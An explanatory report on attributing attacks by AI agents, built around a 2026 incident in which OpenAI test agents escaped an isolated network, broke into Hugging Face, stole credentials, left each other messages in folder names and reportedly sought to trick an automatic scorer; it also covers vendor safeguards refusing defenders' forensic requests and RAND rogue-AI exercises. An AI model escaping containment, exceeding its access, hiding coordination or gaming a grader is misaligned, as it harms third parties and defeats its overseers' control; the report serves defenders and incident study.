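# Which defenses against a suspected rogue AI require knowing the culprit

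## What does it mean to know the culprit behind an AI attack?

In computer security, attribution means finding out what and who is behind an attack. For most of the field's history, attribution ended with people, such as a criminal gang or an intelligence service. AI agents have complicated this. These programs use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and in 2026 some of them broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and outside their effective control. It is only a suspected rogue AI until someone has established both the intentions it violated and the lack of control.

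Defenders usually know very little about such an attack at first. They can take some measures anyway, but others make no sense or do damage if the defenders have the wrong party in mind. There are several things to identify, and a defender can know one of them while knowing nothing about the rest. Rid and Buchanan (2014) conclude in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that almost any response by police, diplomats or armed forces requires identifying the offender first. Lin writes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay, that a victim who wants to stop harm in progress has to identify the instrument or mechanism causing it, which may be just a laptop. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be right because they are about identifying different things.

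### Some terms

An intruder can get into a computer through a flaw in software or by using somebody's credential. A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof that a user or program may have access, such as a password, a digital key, or a token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password). It works for anyone who holds it. Lin gives the example of a spreadsheet that vanishes from an office computer. Network records show that a supervisor's machine deleted it, but an intruder could have been working through her machine without her knowledge.

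Most intruders then need a channel to send instructions to the machines they have taken over and collect the results. Security staff call this command and control. Rid and Buchanan distinguish between servers that attackers own, servers they rent, and bystander systems, which are machines they hijack without the owner noticing. The difference matters to investigators because renting a server leaves registration records with the provider, while a server that the attackers own and maintain may reveal their location.

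An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of malicious activity. The simplest indicators are single items, such as an internet address or a domain name. Others have to be computed, such as a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash. Behavioural indicators are recognisable sequences of actions, such as a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff followed by remote logins to other computers.

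Containment means stopping an attack from doing more harm by isolating the affected machines, cutting the attacker's channel, and cancelling the credentials the attacker holds. It comes before repair and is separate from deciding who is to blame.

### How, what, and who

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels, the lowest of which, tactical or technical attribution, concerns how the attack happened. The evidence is mostly what the intruder left behind, such as indicators, malicious code, the method of entry, the servers, the language settings on the machines that produced the code, and the hours of activity. When the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the command-and-control system checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours on weekdays, except at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to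 fake, but investigators widely use them to corroborate other findings. When technical attribution succeeds, it links the activity to particular tools, machines, addresses, credentials or accounts.

Operational attribution establishes what the attack was. Analysts join separate traces into one campaign with a recognisable operator and aim, drawing also on evidence from outside the logs, such as the political setting or the preparation the attack must have needed. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, required hard-to-get details of the exact machines at the site and probably a set of the same centrifuges for testing. Few governments could have managed that, and a private group was unlikely to. Analysts can also link incidents that they would misread if they looked at each one alone. In 2011 intruders broke into the security firm RSA and compromised a login product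 sold to governments and businesses, and a later intrusion at the arms maker Lockheed Martin reportedly used the compromised product.

Strategic attribution identifies the person, company or state responsible for the campaign and judges why it happened. Analysts weigh the damage, the likely motives and any information from intelligence services, and the result is partly a political judgement. For example, in a campaign that came to light in 1998, foreign spies broke into American government and university networks. Investigators began with forensic data, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old aerial photographs to see whether certain buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. They used this evidence to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

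Uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical evidence to motive. A forensic analyst can often say exactly how an intruder got in, whereas a motive is a hypothesis that investigators have to test. An investigation can also go in the other direction, since an intelligence service may hear of an operation before any technical indicator turns up.

### Machine, person and responsible party

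Lin divides attribution differently, into identifying the machine, the person who started the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken over her computer while working from Greece. The head of the group, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco.

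The machines in this story are Karen's and George's, and the human intruder is George. Technical evidence could lead investigators to both computers, although it could not prove that George himself was typing. It cannot identify the responsible party. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing among them takes a legal and political judgement. He separates "who did it?", to which the answer is George, from "who is to blame?". Clark and Landau, in *Proceedings of a Workshop on Deterring Cyberattacks*, had already noted that attribution might mean identifying the owner of a machine, its physical location, or the individual responsible for the actions.

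Lin's three parts resemble Rid and Buchanan's three levels, but Lin sorts the possible answers by what the investigator names, while Rid and Buchanan sort the work by what the analyst is asking. Operational attribution therefore has no counterpart in Lin. Analysts can establish that one group carried out a series of break-ins, and label that group, before they can name any person or government. In *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues describe how analysts group the tools, servers and habits seen in past attacks into an "intrusion set". There is no agreed threshold for doing so, and the best test of a grouping is whether it predicts later intrusions.

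Lin has a separate category for the person at the keyboard, but Rid and Buchanan have no separate level for that person. They aim to identify an organisation or a government, and treat identifying individuals as a step towards that. In one case they recount, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike started from an online alias, found a real name through registration data, and used the man's photo album to place him at a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

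Investigators can be confident about which party is responsible for an attack without being sure who carried it out. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant reported on a group it labelled APT1, which had spied on a broad range of victims since 2006. Grindal and colleagues describe the case in Lin's terms. The machines were command-and-control servers with known addresses, the human operator was someone using the alias "ugly gorilla", whom Mandiant associated with a man called Wang Dong, and the responsible party was the Chinese army. As Lin reads the report, Mandiant was far less sure of the real names than of the aliases, but still asserted high confidence about the army unit. In other cases, investigators may know exactly who a hacker is but not whether anyone gave the orders.

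### What an AI attacker adds

Both schemes assume that a person is directly behind the attack. Lin allows that the perpetrator might be a computer program, but he means one that somebody set to run by itself. With an AI agent, George's role in Lin's story splits into several, and different parties may hold the evidence about each.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) treats an agent as a language model combined with a software loop and tools, such as a browser or a way to run code. The loop and tools run on machines that the operator controls. The model often runs elsewhere, at a vendor that gives customers access to it over the internet, so an agent can have two hosts. The vendor is not always the developer, since some vendors serve models published by other organisations. "The culprit" may therefore mean any of the following.

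| Possible culprit | What it is | Where the evidence usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy of an agent, at work on a task | The vendor's session logs, and the machine running the agent's software |
| Model | The trained system that the instance calls on, which many unrelated instances may share | The vendor's logs |
| Account | The vendor's customer account behind the model calls | The vendor's customer records |
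| Operator | The person or organisation running the agent | Account records, then ordinary investigation |
| Host | The owner of the hardware on which the agent's software or the model runs | Address registries and hosting companies |
| Developer | The organisation that built the model | Usually plain once the model is known |
| State | A government that ordered, encouraged or tolerated the attack | Intelligence, and political judgement |

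A victim rarely sees much of this. It sees what the agent does on its systems, the network traffic and the accounts the agent uses. According to Chocron and colleagues, none of these identifies the vendor, the session or the customer. The vendor has records of the session and the customer but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. If the operator runs the model on its own hardware, no vendor log exists.

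The account a victim sees may not belong to the attacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports an independent researcher's evidence that in May 2026, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took over two users' accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Anyone who blamed the account holders would have accused two victims.

Suppose a parcel company in Rotterdam notices one night that someone is copying its customer records. The requests come from a server at a dental practice in Lyon, under the login of a warehouse clerk who is at home asleep. They continue for hours without a break, and a different attempt follows each failure within a second, so the staff suspect an AI agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) rates such machine-like pace as poor evidence because it is easy to mimic, and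 puts more trust in behaviour such as doing far more than a task requires. The staff block the Lyon address and cancel the clerk's password, and the copying stops. They have identified one machine and one credential, both of which belong to bystanders.

The dentist lets investigators examine the server. They find a program that takes instructions from a second server, which a marketing agency in Toronto rents from a cloud company in Virginia. The agency has been running an agent there to collect competitors' prices. The agent's software sends its queries to a vendor in California, whose logs contain the agency's account, the session and the name of the model. A laboratory in Paris built that model and published it for anyone to use. The investigators now know the instance, the model, the account, the operator, both hosts and the developer.

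They still cannot say who is to blame. The agent may have gone beyond its task on its own. It may have read a web page where a stranger had planted instructions to steal data, one of the failures Chocron and colleagues describe. Or an employee in Toronto may have wanted the customer list, perhaps on behalf of a government, and be lying about it. The traces in Rotterdam could look the same in each case. Even if the agent did act on its own, more than one party could be responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the agent, its owner, the developers of the software around it or the provider of the model should answer for the harm when an agent misbehaves, but leaves the question unresolved.

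*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adapts the levels to cyber operations that an AI initiates, with states in mind. It separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and holds that an answer to one does not imply an answer to another. (It calls the deployment question "operational", but Rid and Buchanan use that word differently.) Findings about the parties in the Rotterdam case are independent in the same way. Calling an AI rogue requires knowing who was responsible for it and what they intended. That is a strategic finding, which tends to come last, so on the first night a defender can only suspect that an AI is rogue.

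Knowing the culprit can also mean knowing whether a human directed the AI. The experts quoted in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) disagreed about this after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The company had suspected an AI agent days before it learned that OpenAI was responsible.

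## How did Hugging Face stop AI agents it could not identify?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company removed them a week before anyone there knew whose they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well an AI can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test on an isolated network, but the agents found a way out to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might host material about the exercises, and broke in to look for it.

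Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when the culprit was still unknown, and OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. These two documents record most of the response. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reviewed the agents' behaviour, but METR (2026) states that their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. Information about what OpenAI did, and when, therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

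The table lists the main responses in order. The culprit counts as known from the time someone connected the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents.

| Date | Who acted | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 13 | Hugging Face | Cut the intruder's network access | Culprit unknown |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | Closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | Culprit unknown |
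| By July 16 | Hugging Face | Went to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens | Culprit unknown |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Culprit unknown |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Began stopping ExploitGym runs after an alert on its own network | Culprit unknown |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Blocked ExploitGym completely and cut its research workloads off from the internet | Culprit known |
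| July 21 | OpenAI | Announced that its models were responsible | Culprit known |
| July 23 | OpenAI | Reported the main model's family shut down and locked the weights | Culprit known |
| July 25 | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | Culprit known |
| July 29 | OpenAI | Shut down one more version that it had missed | Culprit known |

### Containment without a suspect

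The worst of the intrusion began on Saturday, July 11, when the agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one machine to administrator-level control of several clusters (groups of machines that staff manage together) in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several other internal services.

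Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts eventually exposed the intrusion. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of that account by the Italian IT firm noze, explains that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody rated them as serious enough or connected them in time. The last action that investigators recovered took place on Monday July 13 at 14:14 UTC, about 46 hours after the agents first ran commands on the servers. The security team had already cut network access by then. Missed alerts caused the delay, and knowing the culprit would not have shortened it. One of Hugging Face's fixes was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on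 any day of the week.

The other containment measures targeted what the agents had used. Hugging Face closed the two flaws that had let a dataset run code on its servers, which also shuts out anyone else who tries the same method. It removed whatever the agents had left in place to keep their access, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the affected credentials with new ones. These measures depended on each other. If Hugging Face had rebuilt its machines but left the flaws open, the agents could have come back in the same way, and with valid credentials they might not have needed the flaws at all.

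Hugging Face then began to replace other credentials as a precaution. Copying a password leaves the original in place, so a victim cannot always tell which passwords an intruder has taken. Replacing many credentials takes work and interrupts services, but the victim can do it without knowing everything the intruder stole.

*Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists mass credential rotation and "immutable infrastructure" among the measures that worked. Immutable infrastructure means replacing a suspect machine with a fresh copy of a known-good original instead of repairing it. According to SANS, a security training organisation, this suits attacks by AI agents because it works even if investigators reconstruct a path of attack that never existed. They could easily have done so at Hugging Face, where the records were full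 of the agents' monologues and of test code that resembled real malicious software.

By July 16 Hugging Face had technical attribution and part of the operational attribution. It had tied thousands of actions to one campaign, run by an autonomous agent system that seemed to be built on a security-research tool. It did not know which model the attacker was using, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which is one whose developer publishes it for anyone to run.

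Both suggestions were wrong. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model whose safeguards OpenAI itself had reduced for the test, so nobody had bypassed them. If Hugging Face had acted on its suggestions, it might have pressed a vendor to find a malicious customer or blamed the publisher of an open model, but its containment would have been the same under either theory.

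The security technologist Bruce Schneier points out that a wrong guess could have done much more harm. He writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) that if the model had been Chinese and from a Chinese company, this would have been an international crisis. On July 16, Hugging Face could not have ruled out a Chinese model.

### Commercial models refused to help

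The investigators had records of more than 17,000 actions by the agents, far too many to read by hand. During what it called its "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of these records from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base.

Hugging Face first sent the records to leading commercial models over the internet. The vendors' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. noze reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

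These safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model to attack computers. They work mainly from the content of a request, but an investigator who asks what a piece of malicious code does may send exactly the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it. The vendors had no reliable way to check who was sending a request or why. Hugging Face could contain the attack without knowing who was behind it, but it could not get help from the vendors' systems unless the vendors could verify that it was defending itself.

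The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own hardware. It helped them rebuild the sequence of events, list the indicators of compromise and work out which credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours, when the usual methods would have taken days. Running the model in-house also meant that the investigators did not send any of the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

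The analysis helped contain the attack as well as reconstruct its history. The agents had scrambled much of the data they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the scrambling. A company that relied on the simple search would have left most of the stolen credentials working, unless it replaced all its credentials.

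Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It does not conclude that vendors should drop their safeguards. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, since it hosts them, and it is the only source for the refusals. However, its explanation fits the way such filters work. OpenAI (2026) offered a different remedy, announcing on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models with fewer restrictions. By then Hugging Face had already analysed the attack without OpenAI's models. Such approval helps most when a company has it before an intrusion.

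### How the name emerged

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so after the July 16 disclosure it asked Hugging Face on July 17 whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (The developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates this contact to July 16, but it was based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and written before the written report appeared.) Neither company recognised that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still report only that an AI agent framework was responsible.

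The discovery began at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages to the agents. Responders traced the requests to ExploitGym and began to stop the active runs at 17:37. OpenAI was responding to an attack on its own network and had no indication yet of any link to Hugging Face.

The next day investigators went through files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service. The agents had found its owner's leaked credential online and had been using the account to store material for their attacks. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already rotated two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems.

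Nobody is likely to guess an access token, so whoever had stored these two had almost certainly obtained them, directly or indirectly, from the same theft. But someone else could have stolen the tokens and left them where OpenAI's agents picked them up, since the agents did collect leaked credentials from public places. According to OpenAI's report, the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

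Hugging Face then supplied two more links. Its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The hostname alone would have been weak evidence, since OpenAI could have been a bystander like the dental practice in Lyon. But OpenAI had records of what its own agents had been doing on that server. Together, the two companies' evidence made an outside attacker unlikely.

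Each company held only part of the evidence, as Chocron and colleagues would expect, although the two were already in contact on July 17. If Hugging Face had found the hostname by then and the two companies had compared technical traces instead of discussing OpenAI's data, they might have identified the agents three days earlier.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* asked whether OpenAI would have identified the attack at all if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI's later report partly answers this. OpenAI would probably have learned anyway that its agents held stolen Hugging Face credentials, because the alert came from its own network and its staff found the credentials without outside help. But it needed Hugging Face to confirm what the agents had done with them.

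The agents were identified as OpenAI's a week after the eviction, but more than five weeks later, published accounts still differed on why they had attacked. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises. METR and Redwood Research disagreed after reading roughly 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest.

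### Eviction did not stop the agents at their source

Hugging Face could cancel its passwords and rebuild its servers, but it did not control the test runs that were producing the attacks. OpenAI's report records no further break-in at Hugging Face after July 13, so the containment seems to have worked there. ExploitGym continued at OpenAI for another six days. On July 19 agents gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

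Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model from the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. They regained administrator access using key material and code that earlier agents had left in a shared part of Artifactory. An attack can therefore outlast the agents that started it if other agents can find what they learned or stole. The agents had already used several third parties' accounts and machines, and other organisations were also at risk until OpenAI stopped the runs.

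OpenAI's first measures on July 20 were still local fixes. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents were using to exchange messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test from running anywhere and blocked all outbound network access from its research workloads. Over the following days, it locked down the weights of the prototype's model family, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. It later moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the other copies.

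OpenAI began stopping runs on July 19 because it knew that its own agents were attacking its own systems, so this shutdown did not strictly require anyone to know about Hugging Face. After the link to Hugging Face was made, OpenAI's response was much broader and covered a whole family of models. Although OpenAI was well placed to carry this out as both developer and operator, it took until July 29 to find the last running version.

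Other responses also had to wait until the culprit was identified. Hugging Face had gone to the police without a suspect. After OpenAI came forward, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Official inquiries into OpenAI followed in August.

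### OpenAI's first containment lasted two days

OpenAI had earlier tried to contain the same kind of behaviour on its own network, where it could easily tell whose agents they were. In May its agents had started using an Artifactory server as an improvised message board and had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. The Straits Times has since reported evidence that the agents were probing Hugging Face in the same month. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and noted the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

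The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on July 4. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6 they started a rebuilt server, blocked the vulnerable functions, and stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential that agents had exploited. OpenAI also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

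This worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on July 6. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. That afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages in folder names because they could no longer leave notes in files. By July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

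OpenAI had closed particular routes but had not removed the agents' reasons for looking for them. It later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were more likely to search their surroundings for a way round the problem. OpenAI had also trained the prototype while the first message board was in use, and training had sometimes rewarded it for getting round restrictions. The repairs of July 5 and 6 changed neither these habits nor the exercises.

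Some of this information was available before the restart. The June responders had seen the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or did not understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI knew the operator and the test, and could have found out which models were involved, but it did not understand the behaviour well enough to judge whether a restart was safe.

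Like OpenAI, Hugging Face did not understand the agents' behaviour, and it took much the same measures. It closed flaws, revoked credentials and rebuilt machines. Its containment held, probably because its task was easier. It could shut the agents out completely because they had no legitimate reason to use its internal systems, whereas OpenAI was letting its agents back in, and they needed Artifactory for their assigned work. Hugging Face's defences also had to hold for only about a week before OpenAI stopped the runs, so the case does not show how well those defences would have worked against agents that kept coming back.

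OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the ExploitGym run of June 27 would probably have stopped while staff worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion after the breach, when it already knew what to look for.

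## What does each response need to identify before it can begin?

Hugging Face could cancel a stolen token without knowing who held it, because its servers would then refuse that token from anyone. But its complaint to the police could not lead to a prosecution until somebody found a suspect. Most responses to an attack resemble one of these two. Those that remove access or capacity require identifying an object, such as an address, software flaw, machine or credential. Those that punish or persuade require identifying a party, meaning a person, company or state whose choices the response is meant to change.

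This rule is a synthesis, not an established doctrine. Lin argues that the type of attribution a decision-maker needs depends on the goal, and the rule extends his argument to particular responses. He writes that a victim cannot punish the responsible parties without knowing who they are, and that later attacks are difficult to deter without punishment. A sanction works only on somebody who minds losing money or trade, so it has no effect on a stolen password. If it reaches the wrong party, it gives the real attacker no reason to stop.

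The table applies the rule to eleven responses. The last two columns are inferences from how each response works, not measured results.

| Response | What defenders must identify | Can they undo it? | Who suffers if they are wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block: refuse traffic from an address | Indicator | Yes, quickly | Legitimate users of the same address |
| Patch: fix a flaw in software | The flaw, and nothing about the attacker | Usually, by restoring the old version | The defender's own users, if the fix breaks something |
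| Isolate: disconnect a machine from the network | Machine | Yes, by reconnecting it | People who depend on the machine |
| Sinkhole: redirect traffic meant for an attacker's server | Indicator, usually the server's domain name | Yes, but the interruption has already happened | The owner and users of a legitimate domain |
| Revoke: cancel a password, token or key | Credential | Usually only by issuing a new one | The rightful holder, and services that rely on the credential |
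| Suspend an account | Account | Yes | The account's owner, who may be a victim |
| Shut down compute: stop the hardware or programs running the AI | Machines or running programs, and whoever controls them | Partly, because unsaved work is lost | Other customers, and people who rely on their services |
| Strike back: break into or disable an attacking machine | Machine, and its owner if defenders want to spare bystanders | Often not, if it destroys data | The owner of a bystander system |
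| Seize: take property by legal process | Machine or other property, and its link to the crime | Partly, by returning it | The owner, and anyone who uses the property |
| Sanction: restrict a party's money or trade | Responsible party | Partly, because lost business may not return | The party named, its staff and its customers |
| Retaliate: harm a state in return for an attack | Responsible party | No, if people die or the other state hits back | People in both countries |

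Mistakes generally do more damage further down the table, but shutting down a data centre that serves hospitals could hurt more people than wrongly sanctioning one hacker. Blocking the wrong address inconveniences its users and also lets the attack continue while the defenders think they have dealt with it.

### Finding a machine is different from controlling it

A defender may know which machine is attacking and still have no control over it. In Lin's story of the hijacked computer in Arkansas, investigators have full control of the Defense Department's computer but not of Karen's. They can identify her internet provider from the machine's address and subpoena the subscriber's name, although the provider may no longer have the record. A search warrant would then let them examine the machine. If Karen lived abroad, they might need help from her country's police.

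The investigators therefore do need to find Karen, but because she owns the machine, not because she is to blame. Similarly, when a victim asks a cloud company to suspend an account or switch off a server, the victim has to know which company to ask and the company has to know which account or server to act on, but neither needs to know who the attacker is.

Sometimes the culprit is also the one who can stop the attack. Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its systems by July 13, but the agents were still running on OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had known this, a phone call might have stopped the test runs six days before OpenAI's own alert did. Asking an operator to switch off its agents is a form of persuasion, so the defender must know who the operator is, even when the purpose is only to stop harm.

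Shutting down compute also requires a fairly complete list of the machines that could run the AI. Companies could turn off individual servers, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), strong AI systems run across many computers and can't be shut off at a single point. If each of ten machines can run a rogue AI on its own, defenders who find only nine may not have stopped it.

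Striking back is harder to classify because it can be meant to disable a machine or to punish its user. During the July attack, an agent worked from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that the cloud company Modal ran for a customer. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer had left open an interface that let anyone on the internet run code. Hugging Face could have correctly traced the attack to that sandbox, struck it, and damaged a bystander's work. A defender can carry out such a strike after identifying only the machine, but also needs to know whose machine it is to judge whether to strike.

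Names attached to machines and software can also mislead investigators. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account of a third party's role on July 30, more than a week after OpenAI had come forward. An unknown party had deployed test software under the name of an existing project, CyberGym, but the software had a feature that the original lacks. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's deployment either. A defender could have blocked the software whatever its label, but could not have relied on the label to hold its owner responsible.

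### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Governments have more possible responses than a company does, and many of these depend on naming a culprit. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-playing exercise in which people with experience of government and AI policy chose among them. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the others were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the American president on security, and each run lasted two hours.

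In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president. The second half is set a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

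In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they might have wanted a broad international coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The players considered many of the most effective options mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

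These plans conflict mostly over China. A coalition against terrorists and a joint effort against a rogue AI would both involve working with Beijing, so the president could begin talks without knowing which of the two was responsible, and might only need to rule China out. Ruling out one suspect can be easier than naming the culprit, but it would be difficult here because China might have released the agents deliberately or lost control of them. The players wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack for a similar reason.

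They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would take wherever the attack came from. They listed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All of these are aimed at objects, as we would expect from the rule. Some could still do harm. Isolating a healthy data centre would interrupt its customers' work whether the suspect was China or an AI. Making a plan to disable robots does little harm, but carrying it out could do a lot of damage if the wrong robots were on the list.

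The players had trouble identifying the objects too. In every run they doubted whether the United States could shut down such systems on a large scale, and they asked which ones were riskiest and whether it could switch those off separately. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the attackers reached it, but had none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad categories of critical infrastructure. A government could compile a better list before any attack, without a suspect in mind.

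When the players learned in the second half that a rogue AI was responsible, they knew which plan to follow, but they had no party they could easily punish or persuade. The agents did not communicate, and the players wanted to understand their motives in order to try to communicate with them. They also wanted to counterattack but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

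*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the global internet as responses to an AI that had spread worldwide and posed a catastrophic threat. Such measures require very little identification because they affect almost everyone. Defenders are left with them when they cannot find the particular machines they need to target, and better knowledge of the target allows a narrower response.

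It is hard to know how much weight to give these results. RAND analysts who had watched the discussions picked out the main issues from notetakers' records. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players held each view. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half and asked the players how to respond to that uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that attribution came up as a central problem. The designers also supplied courses of action for discussion and changed the scenario slightly between runs. The players faced no real public, allies or enemies, and most were analysts who do not make such decisions.

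The players' reasons for requesting attribution are more informative than the request itself. Mobilising against China is incompatible with cooperating with it, regardless of who recorded the discussion. The exercise did not test whether the no-regret steps would have worked against the attack. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they do in the second half.

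RAND's later exercises in Europe showed that naming a party does not always help. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, which gave officials some influence over it but also made them reluctant to act against it. That influence no longer helped once a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions. Persuasion helps only if the party can still change what happens, and the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that other people are already running.

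### Bejtlich's case for attribution at every level

Security specialist Richard Bejtlich objects to colleagues who claim that attribution doesn't matter. In *Five Reasons Attribution Matters*, a post on his TaoSecurity blog, he argues that it helps everyone from the technician to the head of government. He distinguishes five levels of decision: tools, tactics, campaigns, strategy and policy.

If defenders know who is attacking, they may know what software to expect and whether ordinary defences can handle it. They may also know how the intruder reacts to being noticed. Some intruders abandon a machine as soon as an administrator appears, while others spread to new machines or fight to keep the one they have. Over months, knowing an attacker's habits can help a security team predict when the next attempt will come, such as over a holiday. Executives may change their company's insurance or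 close a line of business depending on who is attacking. Governments need attribution for diplomacy, sanctions and law enforcement.

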